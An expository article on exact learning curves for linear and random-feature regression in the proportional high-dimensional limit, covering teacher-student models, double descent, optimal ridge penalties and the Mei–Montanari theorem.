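# Learning curves of wide two-layer networks when data grow in proportion to dimension: what Gaussian-feature models predict

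## Teachers, students and samples that grow with the dimension

A learning curve plots a model's error on new data against the number of examples in its training set. Engineers usually measure the curve by training a model on a thousand examples, then on ten thousand, and so on. For a few simple models, theorists can calculate the whole curve in advance. One is a two-layer neural network whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. Its learning curve has an exact formula in the limit where the numbers of samples, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion. The derivation relies on the fact that, in this limit, Gaussian variables (correlated bell-curve noise) with the same means and covariances can often replace the hidden layer's outputs without changing the error. It is less settled how well the resulting curves describe networks with all layers trained on real data.

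Calculating a test error exactly requires the right answer for every possible input, which real data sets do not provide. Theorists therefore define the source of the data themselves. They choose a rule f*, the teacher, that turns an input x (a list of d numbers) into a label. They draw n random inputs and label each one with f*(x), usually plus random noise. The student is the model f that they fit to these n pairs, using no other information about f*. Its test error is the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over new inputs, which theorists can calculate because they know both functions. Some authors compare the student with noisy labels instead, which raises the whole curve by the variance of the noise.

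Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, works through the classic example. The teacher is a perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of w*·x for input x, and the student is another perceptron with weights w. The student's error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If the inputs have no preferred direction, this share is the angle between w and w* divided by 180 degrees, so the student is wrong half the time at 90 degrees and a third of the time at 60 degrees. The error depends only on this angle, however many weights the student has. Physicists call such a summary an order parameter, and exact learning curves are possible when a few order parameters determine the error.

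### A network with a frozen first layer

The two-layer network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each of the N hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, wᵢ·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ, such as ReLU, max(0, z). The second layer adds up the results with weights aᵢ. Ordinary training adjusts all the aᵢ and wᵢ, N(d + 1) numbers in total. The training error is a complicated function of these numbers, and there is no formula for its minimum.

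Now draw the wᵢ at random and leave them alone. Each σ(wᵢ·x) becomes a known number as soon as x is known. These numbers are the random features of x. The output still bends with x, but it is linear in the aᵢ, the only unknowns left, and so training reduces to linear regression. The usual version is ridge regression, which picks the aᵢ that minimise

(1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ))² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ².

The first term is the average squared error on the n training pairs. The second, with its ridge penalty λ, discourages large weights. If Φ is the table of features with n rows, one per sample, and N columns, setting the derivatives to zero gives the linear system (ΦᵀΦ/n + λI)a = Φᵀy/n, which has exactly one solution for any λ above zero. When N is larger than n, many weight vectors fit every label perfectly, and as λ shrinks to zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest Σaᵢ².

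A student network with d = 100 inputs and N = 600 hidden units has 60,600 adjustable weights, or 600 if its first layer is frozen. With n = 300 training samples, the frozen-layer student has twice as many weights as labels, so it can fit all the labels in many different ways. With only 300 hidden units, it would have just enough weights to fit them. This is the interpolation threshold, where test error rises sharply if the ridge penalty is small or zero.

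### Three ways to take a limit

Exact formulas come from taking limits, and the choice of limit determines what they can describe. Classical statistics fixes d and N and lets n grow. The sample then represents the population accurately, and the only remaining question is how fast the error shrinks. The infinite-width limit fixes n and lets N grow. Ridge regression depends on the features only through the similarity they assign to each pair of inputs, which is the average of σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) over hidden units. In this limit the average converges to a non-random function, called a kernel, and the student becomes equivalent to kernel regression.

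In the proportional regime, n, d and N all go to infinity while the ratios n/d and N/d stay fixed. The example above has n/d = 3 and N/d = 6, so it belongs to the same sequence as d = 1,000, n = 3,000, N = 6,000. Neither source of randomness fades in this limit. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, so that the true variance is 1 along every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a classical result on large random matrices, the variances measured from a sample spread out between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², or from about 0.18 to about 2.5 when n/d = 3. Making n, d and N ten times larger doesn't change this range, whereas adding samples at fixed d would narrow it towards 1.

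The error nonetheless approaches a definite value. It sums contributions from many directions, and although each one is unpredictable, the overall spread of the measured variances is the same for practically every sample. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) make this precise in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* for ridge regression on Gaussian features and some others. They split the test error into a bias, which remains even with noiseless labels, and a variance due to the noise. In the proportional regime, the bias and variance match fixed formulas up to relative errors of at most n^(−0.49) and n^(−0.99) respectively, except with probability n^(−10). At n = 300 these bounds would be about 6% and 0.4%, but the theorem applies only above some unspecified minimum n.

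Least squares, the simplest student, shows how much the choice of limit matters. Suppose it is trained on n = 300 samples with d = 100 inputs, the teacher is linear, and the label noise has variance 1. The classical formula for the test error, d/n, gives 0.33. The proportional-limit formula, 1/(n/d − 1), derived in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024), gives 0.50. For Gaussian inputs, the exact average at this size is 100/199, or 0.503, so the classical formula is too low by about a third even with three samples per unknown.

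The two older limits describe the two ends of the frozen network's learning curve. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, when N is fixed and n increases, the error is close to that of kernel regression while n is far below N, peaks at n = N, and then levels off at the error of the best fit that N random features allow. Only the proportional regime describes the middle of the curve, including the peak.

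A frozen network in this regime can learn only the linear part of its teacher, because a general quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 purely quadratic coefficients, and 300 samples are too few to determine them. The nonlinear part of the teacher acts as extra noise. It is also unclear which real problems count as proportional. Loureiro's example is MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. One could treat 70,000 as a multiple of 784 or as a power of it (about 784 to the power 1.67), and a single data set cannot show which is right. Loureiro replies that in many problems a formula from one convenient limit comes close to the error at actual sizes, whatever the "right" limit may be. This is an observation about the cases people have tried, so it needs checking each time.

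### Lazy training, or why anyone froze the first layer

Networks in practical use mostly train all their layers. Theorists took frozen features seriously as a model of them because of a discovery about very wide networks. When a network has an enormous number of weights, each one needs to move only slightly for the output to change a lot. If all the weights θ stay near their starting values θ₀, a first-order expansion is accurate:

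f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, with the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) as fixed features. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), is the neural tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 and showed that, under a particular scaling of the weights, an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent converges to the kernel regression solution. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach then found the same behaviour in other nonlinear models, traced it to the scaling, and named it lazy training.

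For the two-layer network, the gradient has two parts. The derivative with respect to aᵢ is σ(wᵢ·x), the random feature from before. The derivative with respect to wᵢ gives d more features per hidden unit. A frozen network keeps only the first part, so in the running example it has 600 of the lazy network's 60,600 features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari expect frozen and lazy networks to behave alike when they have the same number of parameters, and regard their results on the tangent features as partial confirmation. If they are right, a lazy network of 600 units should be approximated by a frozen one of roughly 60,000 units.

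The larger doubt is whether real networks are lazy at all. Misiakiewicz and Montanari cite experiments in which the linear theory does capture trained networks, in some settings. But whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled. It is lazy when the output is multiplied by 1/√N. When the factor is 1/N, the first-layer weights move far and come to depend on the labels, which is feature learning. This can make a large difference when the teacher depends on only one direction of the input, f*(x) = σ(w*·x), with σ smooth, bounded and increasing. Gradient descent on a single neuron finds that direction from a number of samples of order d log d, whereas frozen and lazy networks keep an error well above zero for any sample size that grows like a fixed power of d. The linear theory therefore fails to describe trained networks for some simple teachers, and only experiments can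 decide whether real tasks resemble them.

### Where the ideas came from

The teacher-student setup predates deep learning. Biehl credits Elizabeth Gardner with starting the statistical physics of learning in the late 1980s, and Loureiro traces the study of a student that learns a random target to a 1989 paper by Gardner and Bernard Derrida. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) describes the full setup, in which one perceptron uses noisy examples to infer a rule defined by a reference perceptron. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) applies the same framework to restricted Boltzmann machines and dense Hopfield networks, which learn patterns without labels.

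The proportional regime comes from the same period. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, concluded that the number of examples should generally scale with the number of adjustable weights if the error is to fall by a finite amount in a large network. Biehl's perceptron calculation shows why. Every example penalises the students that get it wrong, so the total penalty grows with the number of examples. But far more weight vectors lie at right angles to the teacher than close to it, by a factor exponential in the number of weights. The student therefore stays at chance until there are enough examples for the penalty to offset this factor, and copies the teacher when there are a great many. The learning curve between these extremes appears only when the number of examples is of the same order as the number of weights. Seung and colleagues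 also found that the curve's shape depends on the network. Smooth networks improve by a power law in the long run, while some networks with abrupt units jump from poor to perfect performance. Timothy Watkin, Albrecht Rau and Michael Biehl reviewed the field in 1993.

The error peak was also observed early. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, found it in a 1989 paper by Vallet and co-workers, who fitted classifiers to artificial data by least squares and plotted error against sample size. Opper and co-workers derived it theoretically in 1990, and Robert Duin showed it on real data in 2000, plotting error against the number of features instead. It drew wide attention only in 2019, when Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named it double descent and showed it in two-layer networks and random forests as well. Loog and colleagues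 grant that the 2019 paper went well beyond the earlier work, but object that it treated the phenomenon as historically overlooked.

Random features have a separate origin. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows. This linked networks to kernels, but only for untrained networks. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht used random features to speed up kernel methods. A kernel method compares each new input with all n training inputs. They replaced this comparison with N random features, which takes less computation when N is much smaller than n. About a decade later, theorists began using networks with frozen random weights to study deep learning.

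### What different kinds of evidence can show

Many of the formulas were first derived with the replica method, a technique from physics that involves steps nobody has justified in general. Mathematicians have since proved the formulas for ridge regression and other convex problems, but the proofs apply only under their assumptions. The results also hold in a limit, so simulations are needed to check how large the dimension and sample must be for the formulas to be accurate. Loureiro compares the random-feature formula with simulations at d = 500 and n/d = 1.5, and the points follow the predicted curve through its peak. Such a simulation draws its data from the same artificial distribution that the theory assumes, so it cannot test whether that distribution is realistic.

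The usual assumption that inputs have no preferred direction is false for images. In MNIST, the main directions of variation already reveal some of the grouping into digits. Biehl calls the assumption a worst case in a sense, and Loureiro expects it to overstate the error on real data. Both expectations are reasonable, but measurements could overturn them. Reproducing a puzzling behaviour of a large network in a solvable model shows that the model's ingredients are enough to produce it, though the large network may produce it in another way. Testing whether the model can stand in for a fully trained network requires training all the layers, because every other check leaves the first layer frozen.

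## Exact learning curves for a linear student

Without its hidden layer, the student is a linear function of the d inputs, f(x) = b·x, and its learning curve still peaks at the interpolation threshold. The teacher is also linear and produces labels y = β·x + ε, where β is a fixed vector of length 1 and the noise ε has variance τ². The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, so β·x has variance 1 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/τ². The student fits n samples by least squares, with no ridge penalty. In the proportional limit, its error depends on n and d only through α = n/d, the number of samples per unknown coefficient.

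When n is below d, infinitely many vectors b fit all the labels exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. Gradient descent started from b = 0 also ends at this vector, because every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, and the shortest exact fit is the only one that is such a combination.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that the test error E converges to

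E = (1 − α) + τ²α/(1 − α) for α below 1,

E = τ²/(α − 1) for α above 1.

Their proof does not need Gaussian inputs. It covers any independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments.

### Unseen directions and amplified noise

The term 1 − α comes from the part of β outside the span of the training inputs. When n < d, the n inputs span an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The labels carry no information about β outside this subspace, and the shortest solution is zero there. If the labels have no noise, b is the projection of β onto the subspace. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so on average the subspace contains a share n/d of β's squared length, and the student misses the rest. With 50 samples in 100 dimensions, it misses half. Once n reaches d, the inputs span the whole space and the term is zero.

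The terms with τ² come from fitting the noise. Along a principal direction where the training inputs have sample variance s, least squares divides by s to estimate the teacher's coefficient, and the label noise gives the estimate a variance of τ²/(ns). Summing over all directions with s > 0 gives (τ²/n) Σ 1/s. For Gaussian inputs, the exact average of this sum is τ²d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1 and τ²n/(d − n − 1) when n < d − 1. The second formula is the first with n and d swapped, because a matrix and its transpose have the same nonzero singular values. As n and d grow with α fixed, the two averages approach τ²/(α − 1) and τ²α/(1 − α).

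The table shows both parts for τ² = 0.25, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. Its last column is for ridge regression with the best penalty, discussed below.

| α = n/d | Unseen directions | Amplified noise | Test error, no ridge | Test error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
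| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The Marchenko–Pastur law explains the peak. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but at α = 2 the measured variances s run from about 0.09 to 2.9, and the average of 1/s is 2. At α = 1.1 they run from about 0.002 to 3.8, and the average of 1/s is 11. The training inputs hardly differ along a direction with s = 0.002, so fitting even a little label noise there requires a very steep slope. New inputs vary as much along that direction as along any other, so the steep slope produces large errors. At α = 1 the lower edge of the range reaches zero, and the density of measured variances grows like 1/√s near that edge, which makes the average of 1/s infinite.

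With fewer samples than inputs, d − n of the measured variances are exactly zero. The shortest solution ignores those directions, so they add nothing to the noise term. The other n variances move away from zero again as α falls, and at α = 0.5 they lie between about 0.17 and 5.8. This is why the noise term shrinks on both sides of the threshold. The length of b changes in the same way. A formula from Hastie and colleagues gives a squared length of 0.75 at α = 0.5 and 3.15 at α = 0.9, the latter more than three times the teacher's.

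More data can therefore make this student worse. When the noise variance is below 1, the error below the threshold is lowest at α = 1 − τ. Here that is α = 0.5, where the error is 0.75. The error then rises, and between α = 0.75 and α = 1.25 it is higher than the error of 1 from a constant prediction of zero. It returns to 0.75 only at α = 1.33. With 100 inputs and 130 samples, discarding 80 of the samples would lower the error. When the noise variance is 1 or more, the student does worse than the constant prediction at every α below 1.

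If the labels have no noise, the error has no peak and falls linearly with n, reaching zero at n = d. With noise, the limiting error is infinite at α = 1, and the exact average for Gaussian inputs is also infinite whenever n and d differ by at most one. Elsewhere the limit approximates the error well at moderate sizes, and simulations by Hastie and colleagues with n = 200 follow the curves closely. The limit is least accurate near the peak. With d = 100 and n = 110, the exact average is 2.78, against 2.5 in the limit.

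### The best ridge penalty

A ridge penalty λ prevents division by tiny variances. In a direction with measured variance s, the noise contributes τ²s/(n(s + λ)²), which is at most τ²/(4nλ), but the student also shrinks its estimate of the teacher by a factor s/(s + λ). Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ = τ²/α when the squared error is averaged over samples, as it is here. If the squared error is summed instead, the best penalty is τ²d at every sample size. This has a Bayesian explanation. If all directions of the teacher are equally likely, its coefficients behave like independent Gaussian variables of variance 1/d, and ridge regression with this penalty computes their average given the data.

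The resulting error is the positive solution of αE = (1 − E)(E + τ²), a rearrangement of the formula Hastie and colleagues give. At α = 0.5, 1 and 2 it is 0.64, 0.39 and 0.18. The peak has disappeared, and a little algebra shows that it does so for any noise level. Dividing by E gives

α = (1 − E)(1 + τ²/E).

Both factors on the right fall as E rises, so a larger α always goes with a smaller E.

That argument applies only in the limit. In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran, Prayaag Venkat, Sham Kakade and Tengyu Ma proved a version for every finite n and d. With the best penalty for each sample size, the expected test error never rises when one more training sample is added. The theorem requires isotropic Gaussian inputs, a linear teacher and noise of constant variance. They proved a similar result for model size, where the student is trained on a random projection of the inputs and its size is the dimension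 of that projection. In their experiments on more general models, including neural networks, tuning the penalty reduced or removed the peak, but they have no proof for these models.

The best penalty depends on the noise variance and the length of β, which a real learner does not know. Cross-validation largely solves this problem. Its leave-one-out form predicts each label from a fit to the other n − 1 samples and picks the λ with the smallest average error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs and a teacher with a random direction, this choice reaches the same limiting error as the best λ. So a learner can avoid the peak using only the training data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari conclude that double descent results from too little regularisation and is not an intrinsic statistical phenomenon.

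### Inputs with unequal variances

Most real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be their covariance matrix and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal directions. (The subscript distinguishes them from the ridge penalty λ.) Let βᵢ be the teacher's coefficient along direction i. The learning curve now depends on all these numbers, but they enter through one extra quantity, the effective ridge κ. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, define it as the positive solution of

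1 = λ/κ + (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ).

This equation comes from the general form of the Marchenko–Pastur law. A ridge student trained on noiseless labels misses the part λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β of its teacher, where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix. Σ̂ is random, but in large problems λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ acts on average like the deterministic matrix κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where Σ is the true covariance. The student therefore behaves like ridge regression with the true covariance and the larger penalty κ. It learns a fraction λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ) of the teacher's coefficient along direction i and misses κ/(κ + λᵢ).

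For λ = 0 and n below d, the definition reduces to Σᵢ λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ) = n, so the fractions that the student learns add up to n. The fraction is close to 1 in directions with variance well above κ and close to 0 in directions with variance well below it. The effective ridge κ is positive even though the actual ridge λ is zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation, and regard it as a key reason why a model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict well.

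For noiseless labels the test error is

E = (dκ/dλ) κ² Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)².

The teacher's output has variance λᵢβᵢ² along direction i, and the formula multiplies this by the square of the missed fraction. The derivative in front is at least 1, and it is there because whatever the student misses also disturbs what it learns. Misiakiewicz and Montanari make this concrete with an equivalent problem, in which the student measures every direction directly but with extra noise. Write B for κ² Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)² and D for Σᵢ λᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)². Their result, with label noise included, amounts to

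E = B + (D/n)(τ² + E).

The student's error E appears on the right next to the label noise τ² and acts as a second source of noise. A fraction D/n of both ends up in the predictions. Solving for E gives E = (B + τ²D/n)/(1 − D/n), and differentiating the definition of κ shows that 1/(1 − D/n) equals dκ/dλ. Near the interpolation threshold, D/n approaches 1, so the term (D/n)E on the right is almost as large as E itself.

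The isotropic curve, with every λᵢ equal to 1 and λ equal to zero, provides a check on the formula. For α below 1, the definition gives κ = 1/α − 1, so the student misses a fraction 1 − α in every direction. Then B = (1 − α)² and D/n = α. The error without noise is E = (1 − α)²/(1 − α) = 1 − α, and noise adds τ²α/(1 − α), both as before. For α above 1, κ and B are zero, D/n is 1/α, and the error is τ²/(α − 1).

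Wei and colleagues point out that noise needs no separate treatment, because one can replace it with an additional input that has a tiny variance and a very large coefficient, chosen so that it contributes τ² to the variance of the labels. The student cannot learn this coefficient from the sample, so the contribution acts exactly like noise. In high dimensions, therefore, no one can tell from the data whether a label is noisy or comes from a complicated but exact rule. A data set with noiseless labels can still produce a peak if the student cannot learn part of the rule.

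### Eigenvalue decay and alignment

Two properties of a task determine how fast the error falls. One is eigenvalue decay, the rate at which the variances λᵢ shrink from the leading directions to the later ones. The other is alignment, the extent to which the teacher depends on the leading directions.

A small example shows how much alignment matters. Suppose 20 of 100 directions have variance 4 and the other 80 have variance 0.25, so that the average is still 1. With 50 noiseless samples and no ridge penalty, κ is 0.38. The student recovers 91% of the teacher's coefficient in each strong direction and 40% in each weak one, and these fractions, summed over all 100 directions, equal the number of samples up to rounding. If the teacher's output is scaled to have variance 1, the test error is 0.02 when the teacher depends only on the strong directions and 0.88 when it depends only on the weak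 ones. Isotropic inputs would give an error of 0.50. The inputs and the student are the same for both teachers, so no formula based on the eigenvalues alone could predict both errors.

Label noise with τ² = 0.25 adds 0.35 in both cases, compared with 0.25 for isotropic inputs. Unequal variances help a student with a well-aligned teacher by much more than this 0.10 difference.

When the eigenvalues and coefficients follow power laws, the learning curve does too. Wei and colleagues consider λᵢ proportional to i^(−1−γ) and βᵢ² proportional to i^(−δ), with γ above 0 and δ below 1. They cite a 2021 result by Cui and co-workers that, for noiseless labels and the best ridge penalty, the error falls like n^(−γ−δ). This exponent arises because the student learns roughly the n leading directions from n samples, and the total variance of the teacher's output in the remaining directions is proportional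 to n^(−γ−δ). The error can therefore fall quickly even when the eigenvalues decay slowly, if the alignment is good enough to compensate. Whether eigenvalue decay and alignment predict the error on images has to be tested by experiment.

The best ridge penalty also depends on alignment. Hastie and colleagues show that when the teacher has no special relation to the principal directions, some positive penalty always beats none. When the teacher lies in the leading directions, the best penalty can be zero, because the many weak directions already provide enough effective ridge.

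### Three ways to calculate the curve

The derivations so far rest on random matrix theory. Least squares and ridge regression have explicit solutions, so one can write the test error as a function of the sample covariance matrix and prove that it approaches a fixed value. The method is rigorous and gives error bounds. For unequal variances, Hastie and colleagues assume that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent variables with all moments finite, and that the eigenvalues are bounded and do not pile up near zero. For ridge regression, they prove that the formula is accurate to roughly n^(−1/2). Without a penalty, their bound is only n^(−1/7) and requires n/d to stay away from 1. They believe the true accuracy is better. The method is limited because it needs an explicit solution, which most other loss functions do not have.

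The replica method works for a much wider range of losses. It starts from a probability distribution over all possible students that gives more weight to those with lower training error. The aim is to average log Z over data sets, where Z is the distribution's normalising constant. Averaging a logarithm is hard, so the method uses the identity log Z = dZˢ/ds at s = 0 and averages Zˢ instead. For a whole number s, Zˢ describes s copies of the student trained on the same data. Averaging over the data leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps, which are the inner products of the copies with one another and with the teacher. In high dimensions a single set of overlaps dominates, and the method finds it by assuming that all copies are interchangeable, then takes s to zero.

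Loureiro identifies two steps in this calculation that lack a general justification. It takes the limits of large dimension and small s in the wrong order, and it extends a formula derived for whole numbers s to values near zero. The assumption about interchangeable copies is less of a concern, since mathematicians have proved it for convex problems such as ridge regression. The same calculation covers both Bayesian inference and the minimisation of nearly any loss, and Loureiro notes that no rigorous method applies as broadly.

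Gaussian comparison inequalities give a rigorous way to derive learning curves for losses whose minimizer has no explicit formula, such as the logistic loss. They apply when one can write training as a minimum over the student's weights and a maximum over a second set of variables, with the input matrix X appearing only in a product between the two. An inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s relates this problem to a simpler one, in which two random vectors replace the random matrix. For convex problems, the two have the same value in the limit, and the simpler one reduces to a few scalar equations. The method requires convexity and, in its basic form, Gaussian inputs.

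For ridge regression all three methods give the same formulas, so the linear learning curve does not depend on any unproven step.

### What a linear student leaves out

A linear student has exactly one parameter per input, so changing its number of parameters requires changing the input dimension, which also changes the teacher. The curves above therefore cannot show what happens when a network gets wider while its task stays the same, the question that made double descent famous.

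They are also misleading about large models. When n is fixed and d increases, with isotropic inputs and a teacher that uses only inputs the student can see, each new input adds a coefficient to estimate, and the error is always lowest when d is much smaller than n. The error falls again once d passes n, but never to that level. With τ² = 0.25 and no ridge penalty, the lowest error for a student with more parameters than samples is 0.75, compared with 0.083 for a student with four samples per parameter.

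Hastie and colleagues look at two changes to the model that make extra parameters useful. In one, the teacher uses many inputs and the student sees only p of them. The unseen inputs act as noise, and each input that the student gains removes some of it. Suppose the unseen share of the signal is 1/(1 + p/n) and τ² is 0.25. Without a ridge penalty, the student does worse than a constant prediction of zero for every p below n. Its error is lowest in the overparametrised regime, at nearly six inputs per sample, but is still 0.94 there, barely below the constant prediction's error of 1. With the best ridge penalty, the minimum moves to about 1.4 inputs per sample and drops to 0.84. In this model, much of the benefit of extra parameters comes from making up for the missing penalty.

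The other change makes a more convincing case for large p. The labels depend on a small number of hidden variables, 20 in the simulations of Hastie and colleagues, and each of the student's p inputs is a noisy mixture of them. Each added input is therefore another measurement of the same variables. Beyond the threshold the error falls steadily as p grows, and it is lowest when p is far larger than n. The best ridge penalty there is zero, even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise in the inputs already acts like a ridge penalty. It adds nearly the same amount to every sample's inner product with itself and almost nothing to the inner products between different samples. This is a case of perfect alignment, because the teacher lies entirely in the high-variance directions that the hidden variables create.

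The outputs of a random hidden layer resemble these noisy mixtures. Each output is partly a linear function of the network's d inputs and partly a nonlinear remainder that behaves much like independent noise. Such a network can also be made wider without changing its inputs or its teacher.

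## Exact learning curves for a random-feature student

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the limiting test error of a network with a frozen first layer for every n/d, N/d and ridge penalty. With little or no penalty, the error shows double descent. It falls as the network widens, peaks at N = n, then falls again, reaching its lowest value when N is far larger than n.

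In Mei and Montanari's model, the inputs x are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the first-layer weight vectors wᵢ are uniform on the unit sphere. Each wᵢ·x then has mean 0 and variance 1 and is close to Gaussian when d is large. The teacher is the sum of a constant, a linear part β·x with variance F1², and a nonlinear part with variance F*². The labels also carry noise of variance τ². The nonlinear part is drawn at random with no preferred direction, for example as a quadratic function with independent Gaussian coefficients. The student fits its output weights aᵢ by ridge regression with the penalty λ(N/d)Σaᵢ², where the factor N/d keeps penalties comparable across widths.

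### Splitting the activation function

The activation function σ enters the result through three numbers. For a standard Gaussian variable G,

μ0 = E[σ(G)], μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

The line μ0 + μ1z is the best linear fit to σ(z) when z is Gaussian, and μ* is the standard deviation of the remainder. For ReLU, μ0 is 0.40, μ1 is 0.50 and μ* is 0.30. The ratio of the linear part's variance to the remainder's, r = μ1²/μ*², is about 2.75 for ReLU.

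The split suggests replacing each feature with

μ0 + μ1(wᵢ·x) + μ*zᵢ,

where zᵢ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every hidden unit and every sample. The true remainder is not noise at all, since wᵢ·x determines it completely. But it has no correlation with wᵢ·x, and the remainders of two different units have a correlation of order (wᵢ·wⱼ)², or about 1/d. With d = 100, two random weight vectors typically have an inner product of around 0.1, so their remainders have a correlation of around 0.01.

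This is a heuristic, because tiny correlations could add up over N² pairs of units. Mei and Montanari show that this does not happen in their setting. The Gaussian model has the same limiting error as the real features, and at d = 100 and n = 300 its simulated errors lie on the predicted curve. Whether the replacement also works for other features and losses must be proved separately.

### The theorem

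For any fixed λ above zero, the test error approaches

E = F1² × (bias factor) + (τ² + F*²) × (variance factor) + F*².

The bias factor is the error on a linear teacher of variance 1 with noiseless labels. The variance factor is the additional error per unit of noise variance. Both depend only on N/d, n/d, r and λ/μ*². The theorem requires that μ0, μ1 and μ* be nonzero and that σ and its slope grow at most exponentially. ReLU and the sigmoid meet both conditions.

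Finding the two factors means solving two coupled equations for positive numbers ν1 and ν2:

ν1 = (N/d) / (u + ν2 + rν2/(1 + rν1ν2)),

ν2 = (n/d) / (u + ν1 + rν1/(1 + rν1ν2)),

with u² = (N/d)(n/d)λ/μ*². (Mei and Montanari write them with complex numbers. At the point that the theorem uses, their unknowns are purely imaginary, and ν1 and ν2 are the sizes.) The first equation comes from separating one hidden unit from the rest of the network and calculating how the other units and the samples act on it. In a large network one unit more or less hardly changes ν1, so the same ν1 describes the network with and without the unit. Separating one sample gives the second equation.

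The solution has a simple meaning. Let p be the effective number of parameters, meaning the number of output weights that the ridge penalty leaves free. Then N − p = duν1 and n − p = duν2, and with P = ν1ν2,

p/d = P + rP/(1 + rP).

The fraction rP/(1 + rP) is the average share of the teacher's linear coefficients that the student recovers. The other term, P, measures the degrees of freedom the student uses to fit the remainders. Once P is known, the bias and variance factors can be computed as ratios of long polynomials in P, N/d, n/d and r. Mei and Montanari derive these polynomials by writing the test error as derivatives of the log-determinant of an (N + n) × (N + n) matrix that contains the table of features as a block.

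### The curve without a ridge penalty

As λ shrinks to zero, p becomes the smaller of N and n, and the polynomials reduce to short formulas. Let m be the average share of the teacher's coefficients that the student misses. It solves

(1 − m)(1 + 1/(rm)) = min(N, n)/d.

For a linear teacher of variance 1, the test error is then

E = m + (m + τ²)N/(n − N) for N below n,

E = E∞ + (m + τ²)n/(N − n) for N above n,

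where E∞ is the error of a very wide network trained on the same n samples.

Below the threshold, the network estimates β·x from N noisy measurements of x. Even the best combination of these measurements leaves a fraction m of the variance unexplained. Estimating x from N noisy measurements is the same problem as estimating β from n noisy labels, so the equation for m is the linear student's best-ridge formula with N in place of n and 1/r in place of τ². The unexplained part acts like label noise. Least squares amplifies it and the real noise by the same factors as for the linear student, but with N in place of d.

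The table gives the formulas' values for a ReLU network with d = 100 and n = 300. Its last column is for τ² = 0.5, a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.

| Hidden units N | Bias factor | Variance factor | Test error at SNR 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 70 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 9.00 | 6.13 |
| 300 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 330 | 1.48 | 10.32 | 6.64 |
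| 600 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| far above 300 | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The bias and variance factors both diverge at N = n, so the peak remains even when the labels have no noise. The linear student had no peak without label noise. The random-feature student has one because of the missed share m, which is 0.145 at N = n = 300 and has the same effect on the peak as label noise of that variance. Mei and Montanari confirmed the peak in simulations with noiseless labels at n/d = 3. They consider this important because many machine learning tasks have nearly noiseless labels.

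Beyond the threshold, the error falls with every added unit, and the gap between the error and E∞ is inversely proportional to N − n. The best network with fewer units than samples has about 70 units and an error of 0.90. A network with 600 units already has an error below 0.90, and a very wide one has about a fifth of that. Extra parameters helped the linear student only in modified versions of its model. Mei and Montanari's model needs no such modification, and they call it the first natural solvable model in which the best predictions require a very large number of parameters.

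They also calculated the size of the fitted weights, measured by (N/d)Σaᵢ². It grows up to the threshold, then shrinks towards a constant. If it is a fair measure of a model's complexity, a network with more than n units becomes simpler as it gets wider, even though it has more parameters.

A ridge penalty lowers the peak. Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula at n/d = 10 and found that with the best penalty for each width the error falls steadily as N grows, and that the widest network always does best. They read these findings off plotted curves, but they proved that without a penalty both factors diverge at N = n and decrease strictly beyond it. The proof takes λ to zero only after the sizes have gone to infinity. They conjecture that the minimum-norm exact fit, with λ equal to zero from the start, has the same error.

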